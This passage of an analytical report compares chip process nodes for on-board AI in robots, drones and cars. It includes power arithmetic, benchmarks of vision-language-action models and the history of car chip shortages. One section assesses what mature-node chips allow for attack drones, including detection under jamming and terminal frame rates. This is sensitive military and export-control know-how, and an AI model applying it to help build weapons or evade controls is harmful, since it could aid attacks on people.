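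The two findings are consistent if design gains come early in the life of an application and then run out. In 2012 Nvidia's chips still ran neural networks in 32-bit floating point, which left a lot of waste to remove. A designer at 28 nm can remove that waste, as Google did, but so can a competitor at 5 nm, who still has a two- to threefold advantage in energy and about a 20-fold advantage in transistors.

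### Edge chips by node

Horizon Robotics, a Chinese designer of car chips, has sold similar products on several nodes, which makes it a useful comparison for Nvidia's Jetson modules. The table converts all speeds to dense 8-bit operations, without the doubling for skipped zeros. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Hands-on Blackwell for Robotics* calls the T5000's rating of 2,070 a sparse figure, which supports the export classification worked out above. Halving that rating for sparsity and again for the move from 4 to 8 bits leaves about 518. The trade press usually calls the T5000 a 4 nm-class chip.

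| Chip | Year | Node | Dense 8-bit TOPS | Power | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Journey 2 | 2019 | 28 nm | 4 | 2 W | 2.0 |
| Horizon Journey 3 | 2020 | 16 nm | 5 | 2.5 W | 2.0 |
| Horizon Journey 5 | 2022 | 16 nm | 96 | 20 W | 4.8 |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 2022 | 8 nm | 138 | 60 W | 2.3 |
| Jetson T5000 | 2025 | 4 nm class | 518 | 130 W | 4.0 |

Horizon's chips did no more operations per watt when the company moved from 28 nm to 16 nm, but it later more than doubled their efficiency while still using 16 nm. By the companies' own figures, the Journey 5 is also more efficient than both Nvidia modules. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Nvidia's power figures cover a whole module with memory and strong general-purpose cores, and companies count peak operations differently. Still, among these chips, a newer process clearly doesn't always mean higher efficiency.

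The 28 nm chip in the table is also by far the least ambitious design apart from the Journey 3. A big 28 nm chip is possible, since Google's first TPU reached 92 TOPS with a power rating of 75 W. A robot maker that wants Orin-class speed from a mature node would have to build a similar chip, and there are few examples on the market.

### A detector on a small drone

An object detector that does 10 billion multiply-adds (20 billion operations) per frame needs 0.6 TOPS at 30 frames a second. If it uses 30% of the chip's rated peak, the chip must be rated at 2 TOPS. At 2 TOPS per watt, that chip draws about 1 W. This efficiency is realistic for 28 nm, since the Journey 2 achieves it and the first TPU reached 2.3 TOPS per watt, counting only the chip's own power.

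Hovering takes far more power. The minimum needed to hold a drone in the air is W^1.5 / √(2ρA), where W is its weight in newtons, ρ the density of air and A the area its propellers sweep. A 250-gram drone weighs 2.45 newtons, and four propellers 12 centimetres across sweep 0.045 square metres, so the minimum is about 12 W. Propellers and motors waste more than half of what the battery supplies, so the drone actually draws about 30 W.

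The detector therefore adds about 3% to the drone's power use. A 5 nm chip that did the same job with 2.5 times less energy would save 0.6 W, extending a 30-minute flight by roughly half a minute.

### A language model and its memory

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can run a language model, and making the processor on a newer process does not raise that limit. The model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the chip must read all of the model's parameters, or weights, for each token. With 7 billion weights of 8 bits each, that is 7 gigabytes per token. Memory that delivers 100 gigabytes a second therefore allows at most about 14 tokens a second (100 ÷ 7), and the T5000's memory, at 273 gigabytes a second, allows at most 39.

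At 14 tokens a second, the arithmetic requires about 0.2 TOPS, so the 28 nm Journey 2 is more than fast enough. By the figures above, the multiply-adds would take about 0.04 W at 28 nm, and two LPDDR5 modules supplying 100 gigabytes a second would take 6 W. Control and on-chip data movement use much more power than the multiply-adds. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that an Nvidia B300 data-centre processor serving a small language model to one user used 1,120 times the energy of the arithmetic alone.

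Memory bandwidth has been falling further behind processor speed. Ma and Patterson calculate that the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

A newer node matters more when the model reads its input, because the chip can process many input tokens together each time it fetches the weights. Ma and Patterson say computation often limits this stage. Robot models read a lot of input. If a camera image becomes 256 tokens, a 7-billion-weight model does 1.8 trillion multiply-adds per image, and processing ten images a second requires 36 TOPS. Under the assumptions used for the detector, that takes 60 W at 28 nm and perhaps 24 W at 5 nm.

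### Ways round an old node

**Low-precision numbers.** In the 45 nm table, an 8-bit multiplication takes 0.2 pJ, against 3.7 pJ for a 32-bit floating-point one. Going from 8 bits to 4 also halves memory traffic, so the language model above could write 28 tokens a second instead of 14. Dally reports that a 5 nm test chip reached 95.6 TOPS per watt with 4-bit numbers, though at very low voltage and with half of its inputs zero. It lost almost no accuracy on the language model BERT. The limit is rounding error, which reaches 33% for the worst-placed values in a plain 4-bit integer format. The test chip reduced this error by using a separate scale for each small group of numbers.

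Dally and colleagues describe Darwin, a special-purpose accelerator designed for a 40 nm process that compares DNA sequences. Despite the older process, each step takes 3.1 pJ, while a 14 nm Intel processor uses 81,000 pJ, about 26,000 times as much. But Darwin does only this kind of work, and a single memory access uses 2.8 of the 3.1 pJ.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose something similar for language models, a 5 nm-class chip that runs one model design and keeps all the weights next to the arithmetic circuits. The chip has not been built, but in simulation it uses 690 times less energy than the B300 when serving twelve users. The idea would not transfer to 28 nm, where each bit of on-chip memory takes about 0.127 square micrometres. At that size, 1.7 billion 8-bit weights would fill more than 1,700 square millimetres, twice the area of the largest chip that a factory can make in one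 piece.

Analog circuits can multiply numbers inside the memory that stores them, by adding up small electric charges. *IMC-CLINIC* compares a 28 nm circuit of this type, at 127.5 TOPS per watt (converted from a 1-bit rating), with a digital 28 nm multiplier at 5.1. The comparison leaves out the rest of a working chip. Analog computing in memory suits old processes particularly well. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) finds that the node barely affects the energy efficiency of analog designs, although it does affect how much fits in a given area.

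Commercial memory chips with small digital processors inside have given mixed results. *Data Gravity* reports that in tests, one such product, UPMEM, used 11% to 20% less energy on some database operations and 58% more on others. Ma and Patterson point out that software has to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes to use such memory, which they consider more practical for mobile devices than for data centres.

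High-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips, works with processors made on older processes. In 2015 AMD sold a 28 nm graphics card whose high-bandwidth memory delivered 512 gigabytes a second. Ma and Patterson list a current stack at 1,638 gigabytes a second for 40 W, 2.4 times the bandwidth per watt of LPDDR5. They also call this memory infeasible for mobile devices, and its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025. 3A090 also covers it, so a Chinese designer who used it to escape one control would depend on a part restricted by another.

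Designers can get more computing speed on an older process by combining several chips. Simba, a research accelerator that Nvidia built on a 16 nm process, joins 36 small chips in one package and reaches 128 TOPS. Several chips can also have several sets of memory, which raises the token limit. But combining chips doesn't reduce the energy of each operation, and traffic between the chips adds to it. Ma and Patterson note that language-model work sends small, frequent messages, so delay on the links matters more than link capacity.

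### What a battery allows

Using an older process makes almost no difference for motor control, balance or a single object detector. The disadvantage becomes serious when a machine runs a large model on live video, and whether a 28 nm chip is feasible for that task depends on how much power the rest of the machine uses.

A humanoid that draws 300 W can power the 60 W, 28 nm chip from the example above. A battery that lasts two hours without the model would last 100 minutes with that chip and 111 minutes with the 24 W, 5 nm chip. Neither chip is practical for a 250-gram drone, whose 30-minute flight would shrink to 10 minutes at 28 nm and about 17 at 5 nm, before counting the weight of the chip and its cooling. The node matters most for machines in between. A drone of about a kilogram hovers on roughly 100 W, so a 30-minute flight would last 19 minutes with the older chip and 24 with the newer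 one. The 28 nm chip would also need a rating of 120 TOPS to do this work, more than Google's first TPU.

A middle node such as 7 nm avoids most of this penalty. TSMC advertised that its 5 nm process uses 30% less power than its 7 nm process at the same speed, so a 7 nm version of the 24 W chip would draw about 34 W. The kilogram drone would then fly for about 22 minutes, much closer to the 5 nm result than to the 28 nm one.

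## Laboratory tests of robot and drone AI on small computers

The battery figures above are estimates, but researchers have also timed models on actual boards. In 2026 many of them wanted to know whether vision-language-action models can run inside a robot. Few name the process node of the chip they used, so for most boards the node information comes from makers' descriptions and the trade press. The node matters because running a model successfully on Nvidia's Orin (8 nm) or Thor (4 nm class) doesn't show that a 28 nm chip could run it adequately.

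### Flight controllers

Learned flight controllers need the least computing. The Crazyflie, a 27-gram research drone, flies on a 168 MHz microcontroller made on a 90 nm process. According to *REFLEX* (2026), a paper on drones that recover from collisions, a 5,000-parameter neural network runs 500 times a second on this drone. The chip has 336,000 clock cycles per pass, about 67 per parameter, and a multiply-add takes only a few. *REFLEX* also cites a neural flight mode that runs 650 times a second on the Pixracer Pro, a flight controller with a 40 nm microcontroller. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes such a mode as an add-on for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot.

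Memory is a tighter limit than speed. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Prediction of PID Controller Gains for Quadrotor UAVs* (2025), engineers chose a network of 128 × 128 neurons to fit on a Pixhawk flight controller.

So mature-node chips can run learned flight control. But these networks take estimates of the drone's position and speed as input, not camera images. *REFLEX* points out that a hard collision corrupts those estimates. Keeping a drone level is also weak evidence that the same chip could find a target.

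*F2F-AP* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm. Its whole-body controller runs on an onboard Jetson Orin, which is probably far more powerful than the controller needs, so the test doesn't establish the minimum computing power required.

### Object detection and camera guidance

Older chips have the longest test record with object detectors. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) collects speeds from other studies and from manufacturers. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone* (2026) and *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), both about aerial images, report their own tests.

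| Board | Usual node | Detector | Frames per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 20 nm | EfficientDet-Lite1 | 11.5 | *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 nm | EfficientDet-Lite1 | 43.5 | *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* |
| Hailo accelerator | 16 nm | YOLOv8m | 67.3 | *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* |
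| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 nm | LAF-YOLOv10 | 24.3 | *LAF-YOLOv10* |
| Jetson AGX Orin 32GB | 8 nm | LAF-YOLOv10 | 65.4 | *LAF-YOLOv10* |
| Raspberry Pi 5, no accelerator | 16 nm | Aerial person detector | 15.0 | *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* |

The first two rows are the most direct comparison because they use the same detector. The 8 nm board was 3.8 times as fast as the 20 nm one, but it is also a much newer design. The 16 nm chip from Hailo, an Israeli company, outperformed Nvidia's small 8 nm board while running a far more accurate detector (a score of 49.2 out of 100 against 28.0). Hailo reported its own result, so it is probably a best case.

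Engineers can also make up for a slow chip by redesigning the detector. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists results for finding vehicles in drone photographs on the Jetson Nano, whose chip is older than any that US law calls advanced. YOLOv4, a standard detector, ran at 1.2 frames a second with an accuracy score of 97.1. YOLO-RTUAV, a slimmer design, ran about ten times as fast, at 12.4 frames a second, and scored 93.7.

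Power use is harder to estimate. The Orin Nano drew 11.4 W while processing 24.3 frames a second, compared with the 1 W estimated earlier for a 28 nm detector chip. That estimate covered only an accelerator doing 8-bit arithmetic, while the measurement covers a module with a general-purpose graphics processor doing 16-bit arithmetic. If a 250-gram drone could carry such a module at all, its flight time would fall from 30 minutes to about 22.

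The person detector added 0.43 W to the 2.28 W that a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer, draws when idle, but it was processing only two frames a second. The testers published no energy figure for full speed because their power recordings at that speed failed a quality threshold they had set in advance.

A chip's peak rating is a poor predictor of how fast it runs AI models. Nvidia rates the AGX Orin 32GB at five times the TOPS of the Orin Nano, but the AGX Orin ran the same detector only 2.7 times as fast.

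Steering by camera takes more computing if the drone also has to follow instructions. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a small model for drones that runs on a Jetson AGX Orin. The model takes 51 ms to produce one steering command, including 48 ms to read the image and the instruction. It takes 150 to 165 ms to describe the scene in one to three sentences. At 30 km/h, the drone travels about 0.4 metres while the model produces a command and up to 1.4 metres while it writes a description, so steering has priority and descriptions run in the background.

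### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model works in three stages. An encoder turns camera images into tokens, a language model processes these tokens together with the instruction, and an action generator produces the movements. Many recent generators start from random numbers and correct them in several passes, often ten. Others generate movements one token at a time, the way a chatbot generates text.

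The second method, writing movements as tokens, is much slower. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models on a Jetson Thor and an AMD laptop processor. One run of a model on Thor took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds, and the number of parameters explained little of the difference. VLA-0, with 3.8 billion parameters, was 53 times slower than Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, with 3.1 billion, because VLA-0 writes 208 tokens for each batch of movements.

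Models that reason in words before they act were also among the slowest, at 2.4 and 4.5 seconds per run. Reasoning took up about 91% of that time. When Xu and colleagues made one of these models skip its reasoning, the time fell from 2.4 seconds to 142 ms. They didn't measure task success for any model, so their tests don't show whether the robot could still do its job without the reasoning.

Researchers have most often timed π0 and π0.5, two models from the American company Physical Intelligence. The table draws on work by Xu and colleagues and on *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *RTPolicy* (Hou, Ni and colleagues, 2026).

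| Chip | Usual node | Model | Time per run | After software work | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 8 nm | π0.5 | 1,421 ms | 271 ms | Yang and colleagues |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 8 nm | π0 | 921 ms | – | Zhou and colleagues |
| Huawei Ascend 310P | uncertain | π0 | 818 ms | 350 ms | Zhou and colleagues |
| Intel Arc Pro B60 | 5 nm | π0 | 307 ms | – | Zhou and colleagues |
| Jetson Thor | 4 nm class | π0 | 246 ms | 163 ms | Zhou and colleagues |
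| Jetson Thor | 4 nm class | π0.5 | 458 ms | 133 ms | Yang and colleagues |
| Jetson Thor | 4 nm class | π0.5 | 318 ms | 44 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| D-Robotics RDK S600 | probably 7 nm | π0.5 | – | 136 ms | Hou and colleagues |
| RTX 4090 (desktop) | 5 nm class | π0 | 102 ms | 35 ms | Zhou and colleagues |

On Thor alone, times for π0.5 range from 44 ms to 458 ms. Some of that gap comes from different test set-ups (the 44 ms run used two camera images and 4-bit and 8-bit weights), but most of it comes from software. An Orin with well-written software was faster than a Thor without it. A slow time therefore probably doesn't show the chip's limit, at least until somebody has spent a few months improving the code.

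Chips made on newer process nodes don't always use less energy, either. Zhou and colleagues measured each device with a physical power meter while it ran π0. Thor used 1.3 kilojoules, the 8 nm Orin 1.9, the Ascend 2.6 and the 5 nm Intel card 6.4. The Intel card was the cheapest at $599, while Thor cost $3,400.

Memory matters more than peak speed. Thor's peak 16-bit speed is 4.4 times that of the AMD chip, but the two have almost the same memory bandwidth, and four of the 19 configurations that Xu and colleagues timed ran faster on the AMD chip.

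Chinese chips can run such models too. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), from the chip company Huixi, reports 11.69 runs a second for a model about the size of π0.5 on the company's own 7 nm chip, the R1. Huixi reached that speed partly by choosing a language model that represents each camera image with 64 tokens instead of 256. Huixi also says its model matches π0.5 on tasks. That is the company's evaluation of its own product, but the speed is plausible for a chip with 500 TOPS. In *EdgeFM* (2026), engineers fitted SmolVLA, a much smaller model, into the 5 gigabytes of memory available to the AI processor on Horizon's Journey 6M, which the trade press also describes as a 7 nm chip.

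### How a robot copes with a slow model

The model predicts a batch of movements, called an action chunk, and the robot carries them out while the model computes the next batch, so the robot doesn't have to wait before each movement. In Xu and colleagues' first configuration, π0.5 took 405 ms per run but produced 50 movements, or 8 ms per movement. In LIBERO, a standard set of simulated table-top tasks, the robot makes one movement every 50 ms. On Thor, 10 of the 19 configurations produced movements fast enough to keep up.

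A robot whose computer keeps up can still do the task badly, because the later movements in a chunk rest on an old picture of the scene. Hou and colleagues measured this effect on a real two-armed robot that had to stack two blocks and put a cup over them. It succeeded 94% of the time with ten fresh predictions a second, 88% with five, and 70% with two. Because the model stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of slower predictions, which makes it useful for judging older-process chips. The 24-point drop would probably be smaller on an easier task.

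Better methods can recover much of the loss. Yang and colleagues simulated a delay of nine movements, or 0.45 seconds at LIBERO's pace. On one group of tasks, a method that predicts only the future positions of the robot's own joints succeeded 98.8% of the time with a delay of one movement, but 30.1% with a delay of nine. Their own method adds a 40-million-parameter network that predicts how the whole scene will change during the delay, and it still succeeded 97% of the time at the nine-movement delay.

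They then had a real robot fold clothes with a Jetson Orin on board. It folded the cloth in 0 of 10 attempts with plain chunking and in 8 of 10 with their method. With an RTX 4090 desktop card doing the computing, it succeeded in 7 of 10. Ten trials are too few to show a difference between 7 and 8, but the difference between 0 and 8 is not due to chance.

Another approach is to put a slow planner above a fast controller. In π0.5 the language model is the large part and the action generator the small one, so the robot can run the language model occasionally and the generator often. Yang and colleagues did this on the Orin, calling the language model only when the network that predicts the scene reported high uncertainty. This alone cut the robot's reaction time from 1,421 to 675 ms, and better software cut it to 97 ms.

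The gain on a faster chip looks smaller. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.46 times on Thor. All four work at Nvidia, and they used a model of the hardware rather than measuring the speed-up on a robot.

A robot can also leave the heavy computing to another machine. The four-legged robot mentioned above gets its arm movements from a desktop graphics card five times a second, and only the body controller runs on board. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the work similarly for a Crazyflie drone. The learned policy runs on another machine and sends the drone target turning rates and thrust, which a fast conventional controller on board follows.

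Jiang and colleagues calculated how long π0 takes to respond when it runs on the robot or over a radio link. Running the model on Thor inside the robot takes 53 ms. With a B100 data-centre processor nearby, the whole round trip takes 8 ms over the latest Wi-Fi, 28 ms over 5G and 73 ms over 4G. Over 4G to a distant data centre, it takes 273 ms. Splitting the model between the server and the robot is slow, because sending the language model's intermediate results to the robot takes 258 ms over 5G.

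The B100 and the RTX 4090 both exceed the export-control limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP). The RTX 4090, for example, does about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 5,280. So a Chinese company that runs its robot's AI on a server with either chip, so that the robot doesn't need a large processor, replaces an uncontrolled chip with a controlled one, though it could use several weaker servers instead.

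### Making the model smaller

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits reduces memory traffic, but the loss in task success varies a lot. Zhou and colleagues reduced the weights of OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to 4 bits. Average success in simulation fell from 76.5% to 67.7%, and success on tasks that involve different objects fell from 88.4% to 64%. The model ran only 1.14 times faster.

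Xu and colleagues made newer models run 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast by mixing 4-bit and 8-bit weights, using software written for Thor. GR00T's movements were almost identical to those of its 16-bit version. π0.5's were close on most images and visibly different on a few. Nobody ran the tasks, so it is unclear whether those differences would have mattered.

Using fewer correction passes has little effect on success. Hou and colleagues found 81.4% success with four passes and 78.6% with ten, so the extra passes didn't help. Zhou and colleagues had a real robot arm clear a table while their software reused results between passes. The time per run fell from 95 to 74 ms, and success fell from 76% to 70% (38 versus 35 successes in 50 trials), a difference that chance could easily produce.

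A small model built for one job performs best. Hou and colleagues designed one that compresses three camera views from 900 tokens into 12. On their real robot, it succeeded in 72% of attempts across three tasks, compared with 52% for π0.5 trained on the same demonstrations. It runs in 143 ms on a Jetson Orin NX, where π0.5 was too slow to be practical, and in 87 ms on the RDK S100, an 80 TOPS board from the Chinese company D-Robotics.

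However, the robot needs a separately trained model and 200 demonstrations for each task. On the hardest task, fitting parts into slots, it succeeded only 30% of the time. The team measured success while running the model on an RTX 4090, so the performance of the 8-bit version on the small board is unknown. Several members of the team work for D-Robotics, which sells the board.

Papers recommend distillation, which trains a small network to copy a larger one, more often than they test it. Zhou and colleagues list it as future work, and so does *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026). Without measurements on a board, one can't say how much it would lower the success rate.

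### Tests on chips of 16 nm and older

Chips made on 16 nm and older processes have passed real tests of flight control and object detection. *BlankSkip* (2026), a detector project for the Crazyflie drone, targets the GAP8, a processor usually described as 55 nm, with eight main computing cores and about half a megabyte of on-chip memory.

For vision-language-action models, the evidence is much more limited. Of these groups, only Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran one on a mature node. In *Lite VLA*, they used a small model on a Raspberry Pi 4, which has a 28 nm chip, to drive a wheeled robot. The paper's summary gives about 11 seconds per decision, but in the results table that is the time for the unmodified base model. The version adapted to drive the robot takes about 18 minutes at full precision and about 2 minutes with most weights cut to 4 bits. Cutting all the weights to 4 bits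 reduced the time to 1.5 minutes but made the commands unstable. The board also slowed down as it heated up. The paper gives no success rate.

The Pi 4 is a poor guide to how well 28 nm chips can run such models, because it has no AI accelerator. Its four general-purpose cores peak at about 0.05 trillion 32-bit operations a second, while Horizon's Journey 2, also a 28 nm chip, does 4 trillion 8-bit operations a second. An accelerator can even reverse how models rank on energy use on the same board. *Towards automatic smoke detector inspection* (2026) describes a test of six detection models on a Raspberry Pi 4B, in which YOLOv5 used the most energy on the ordinary processor and the least with a Google Coral accelerator.

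None of these studies ran a vision-language-action model on a 28 nm accelerator. Such a test may well exist, but until someone produces one, claims about using mature-node chips in robots that rely on these models are based only on calculations.

According to counts published by Xu and colleagues, their fastest version of π0.5 does about 2.7 trillion operations per run, 2.2 trillion of them while the language model processes its input, and fetches about 4.8 gigabytes of weights. Two runs a second therefore require 5.4 trillion operations and 10 gigabytes a second. A chip that sustains 30% of its peak, as in the earlier drone example, would need a peak of 18 TOPS, or 9 W at the Journey 2's efficiency of 2 TOPS per watt. But Thor averaged only about 12% of its 8-bit peak on this model, and at that rate the 28 nm chip would need 45 TOPS and 23 W. Ten runs a second would take between 45 and 113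 W.

A 28 nm chip could probably run π0.5 a few times a second in a humanoid, which has about 300 W available. Running it ten times a second would be a serious drain on the humanoid's power, as would running it even twice a second on a small drone. The estimate assumes software as good as the best available for Thor, which took considerable effort to write for a chip with far more users.

### Where the results don't carry over

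Some published speeds leave out part of the work. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports times on an RTX 4090 that start once the images are in the graphics card's memory, so they exclude preparing and copying the images. Xu and colleagues found that preparing the images and text took 39% of the run in their fastest version of GR00T on Thor.

Calculated speeds are less reliable because real hardware can be much slower. The lunar docking paper gives a theoretical minimum of 108 ms for its model on an RTX 5090, but the measured time was 225 ms. Its 340 ms figure for Thor is only calculated, so a real Thor would probably be slower. For π0 on Thor, Jiang and colleagues calculated 53 ms, while Zhou and colleagues measured 163 ms at best.

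Heat and power limits can also slow a model. Xu and colleagues kept the timed runs of most models within 90 seconds, which is too short to show whether a sealed robot would slow down on a hot day. When Yang and colleagues lowered the Orin's power limit from 50 W to 30 W, π0.5 slowed from 1.4 to 2.3 seconds per run.

The main problem for a factory is reliability. The best real-robot result above, 94% on stacking and covering, would mean 60 failures in a shift of 1,000 cycles, and those tests used known objects on a fixed table. Speed is a smaller problem. An arm bolted to the floor has mains power and a network cable, so the company can put a large computer beside it, even one with inefficient chips.

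The requirements for a weapon are nearly the opposite of those for a factory robot. An army that sends many cheap drones can accept failure rates that would shut a factory, and a drone that isn't coming back can use its whole battery on the way. When an enemy jams its radio, the function the drone most needs on board is detection, which is also what older chips do best.

Frame rate could still matter at the end of an attack. At 30 metres a second, a drone flies 2.6 metres between frames with the 20 nm Jetson Nano and 0.7 metres with the 8 nm Orin Nano. The accuracy scores come from standard image collections, in which the subjects are not trying to hide. A camouflaged vehicle that fills a few pixels of a shaky picture is much harder to detect. One remedy is a larger detector that processes larger images, but this would use up much of the spare speed that makes an old chip look sufficient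 in the laboratory.

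## Evidence from cars

Cars have carried on-board AI for longer than any other mass-produced machine. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes chips for driver-assistance cameras, put its first chip into production cars in 2008 and has since supplied more than 200 million vehicles. Cars show what manufacturers were willing to sell to the public and what happened to those manufacturers when a shortage or a government cut off their chips, whereas laboratory tests show what a chip can do under good conditions.

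### How many chips, and how old

A typical passenger car in 2025 had about 900 chips, 93% of them made on legacy (mature) nodes, according to Boulay's *The next automotive semiconductor cycle*, an analysis from the market research company Yole Group. That leaves about 60 made on newer nodes. More than 700 are power and analog chips, which switch currents or read sensors and are typically made on 350 nm to 40 nm processes. The car also has more than 90 microcontrollers.

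Other counts differ. EP&T's *Semiconductor devices achieve new heights through the transformation of the supply chain* (2024) gives an earlier Yole estimate of 850 chips per car in 2022, worth about $540, rising to 1,080 chips worth $912 by 2028. The chipmaker Texas Instruments estimates 1,400 for the average car, according to WardsAuto. The counts probably differ because the companies include different cars and parts. All of the estimates suggest that cars use many cheap chips, which average about 64 cents each in Yole's 2022 figures.

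Most of these parts will stay on old processes. Analog chips for cars typically use processes of 90 nm or older, and S&P Global sees technical and commercial reasons for this to continue. Parts that must withstand high voltage gain little from smaller transistors. An analyst told The Register (2021) that some car chips were still made with the processes used for PC chips in 2005.

Boulay writes that the processors that run driver assistance use nodes as advanced as 5 nm and can cost more than $100 each, about as much as 150 average car chips. The 93% figure is therefore almost no evidence about whether a car's AI could run on a mature node, because nearly all of that AI runs on chips in the other 7%.

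### Two shortages of cheap chips

In early 2020, carmakers cut their chip orders when the pandemic closed their factories. Chip factories sold the capacity to makers of computers and phones, and when car sales recovered, too little was left. Boulay attributes the severity of the shortage to carmakers' reliance on processes between 180 nm and 40 nm, which make more than two-thirds of their chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the industry would build 7.7 million fewer cars that year and lose $210 billion in revenue, or about $27,000 for each car not built. Many of those cars were held up by parts that cost a dollar or two.

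Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, told carmakers to move to newer processes and offered them as many 16 nm chips as they wanted. He told Fortune (2021) that building new factories for old processes "just makes no economic or strategic sense". The industry mostly built them anyway, with TSMC and GlobalFoundries putting billions into older-process factories. By 2025, according to Boulay, new 90 nm, 55 nm and 40 nm lines had greatly reduced the bottleneck.

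The second shock was political and involved Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech that makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts. Nexperia sells more than 100 billion parts a year. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as $2.04 billion, so the average part costs about two cents.

US export controls contributed to the dispute. BIS had put Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, and a September 2025 rule would have extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed organisations, including Nexperia. Within days, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, citing national security, and China blocked exports from the company's plant in Dongguan. That plant had accounted for about 70% of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's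 *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. A few weeks later, the Dutch headquarters stopped sending the plant wafers, the silicon discs that carry unfinished chips.

Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. It estimated the loss at about 110,000 cars and 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) of operating profit. Nexperia's Chinese sites were preparing to ship again by early November 2025 (Chaiyaporn, 2025, *Nexperia's China Chip Shipments Resume Amid US-China Trade Truce*), but customers remained short of parts for months. In July 2026, Nexperia was still telling customers that capacity was rising week by week (*Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch*, 2026).

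Nexperia has since split. Its Chinese half found local wafer suppliers and moved from 6-inch and 8-inch wafers to 12-inch ones, which each yield more chips. The Chinese half's chief executive, John Chang, says that almost all of its production is now local and that it delivered more than 40 billion chips in eleven months. Those are the company's own figures, published on a Chinese state news site in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026). The Dutch half booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that it is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants.

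Robots use the same kinds of parts as cars, so a robot maker could lose weeks of production because it lacks a two-cent transistor. But the Nexperia dispute suggests that cutting off mature chips would not hold back a Chinese robot maker for long, because Nexperia's Chinese half rebuilt its supply less than a year after losing its wafers. Western buyers are probably more exposed. BIS surveyed US companies in 2024 about mature chips from China and found that users had limited knowledge of where their chips came from, according to its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*.

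### Driving computers, node by node

Processors for driver assistance moved from 40 nm to 4 nm in about twelve years. The speeds in the table are advertised peaks, and only some companies count operations skipped because they involve zeros, so the figures are good only for order-of-magnitude comparisons. 虎嗅网's *比亚迪发布4nm智驾芯片璇玑A3，五家车企自研芯片加速，第三方芯片企业承压* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, gives the speeds of the four Chinese carmakers' own chips. The other speeds come from the chips' makers.

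| Processor | In production | Node | Advertised TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye EyeQ3 | 2014 | 40 nm | 0.26 |
| Mobileye EyeQ4 | 2018 | 28 nm | 2.5 |
| Tesla HW3 (one of two chips) | 2019 | 14 nm | 72 |
| Nvidia Xavier | 2020 | 12 nm | 30 |
| Horizon Journey 3 | 2020 | 16 nm | 5 |
| Mobileye EyeQ5 | 2021 | 7 nm | 24 |
| Black Sesame A1000 | 2022 | 16 nm | 58 |
| Nvidia Orin | 2022 | 8 nm | 254 |
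| Huawei MDC 610 (whole computer) | 2022 | 7 nm | 200 |
| NIO NX9031 | 2024 | 5 nm | over 1,000 |
| Horizon Journey 6P | 2025 | 7 nm | 560 |
| XPeng Turing | 2025 | 5 nm | 750 |
| Li Auto M100 | 2026 | 5 nm | 1,280 |
| BYD Xuanji A3 | 2026 | 4 nm | 700 |

Tesla began with Mobileye's chip, switched to Nvidia in 2016 and put its own chip into cars in 2019. Horizon and Black Sesame are Chinese companies that sell driving chips to carmakers. The Chinese carmakers NIO, XPeng, Li Auto and BYD used to buy all their driving chips and now design some themselves.

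The advertised speed of NIO's chip is about 400 times that of the EyeQ4. Moving from 28 nm to 5 nm fits roughly 10 times as many transistors into the same area in real chips, so the newer process explains only part of the increase. Much of the rest comes from larger chips that draw far more power, and from the changes in number formats and circuit design that also sped up data-centre chips.

### What the older chips could do

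Tesla's first Autopilot used the 40 nm EyeQ3 to keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. In 2020, NIO released a system that used the 28 nm EyeQ4 to follow a planned route on the motorway, changing lanes and taking exits by itself. Li Auto did much the same in 2021 with two 16 nm Journey 3 chips, which have a combined 10 TOPS.

City driving required more computing. In September 2022, XPeng began offering assisted driving on Guangzhou's city streets in a car with Nvidia's 12 nm Xavier chip. Two months later, Tesla opened its city-driving software to every North American customer who had paid for it, on cars with two 14 nm chips.

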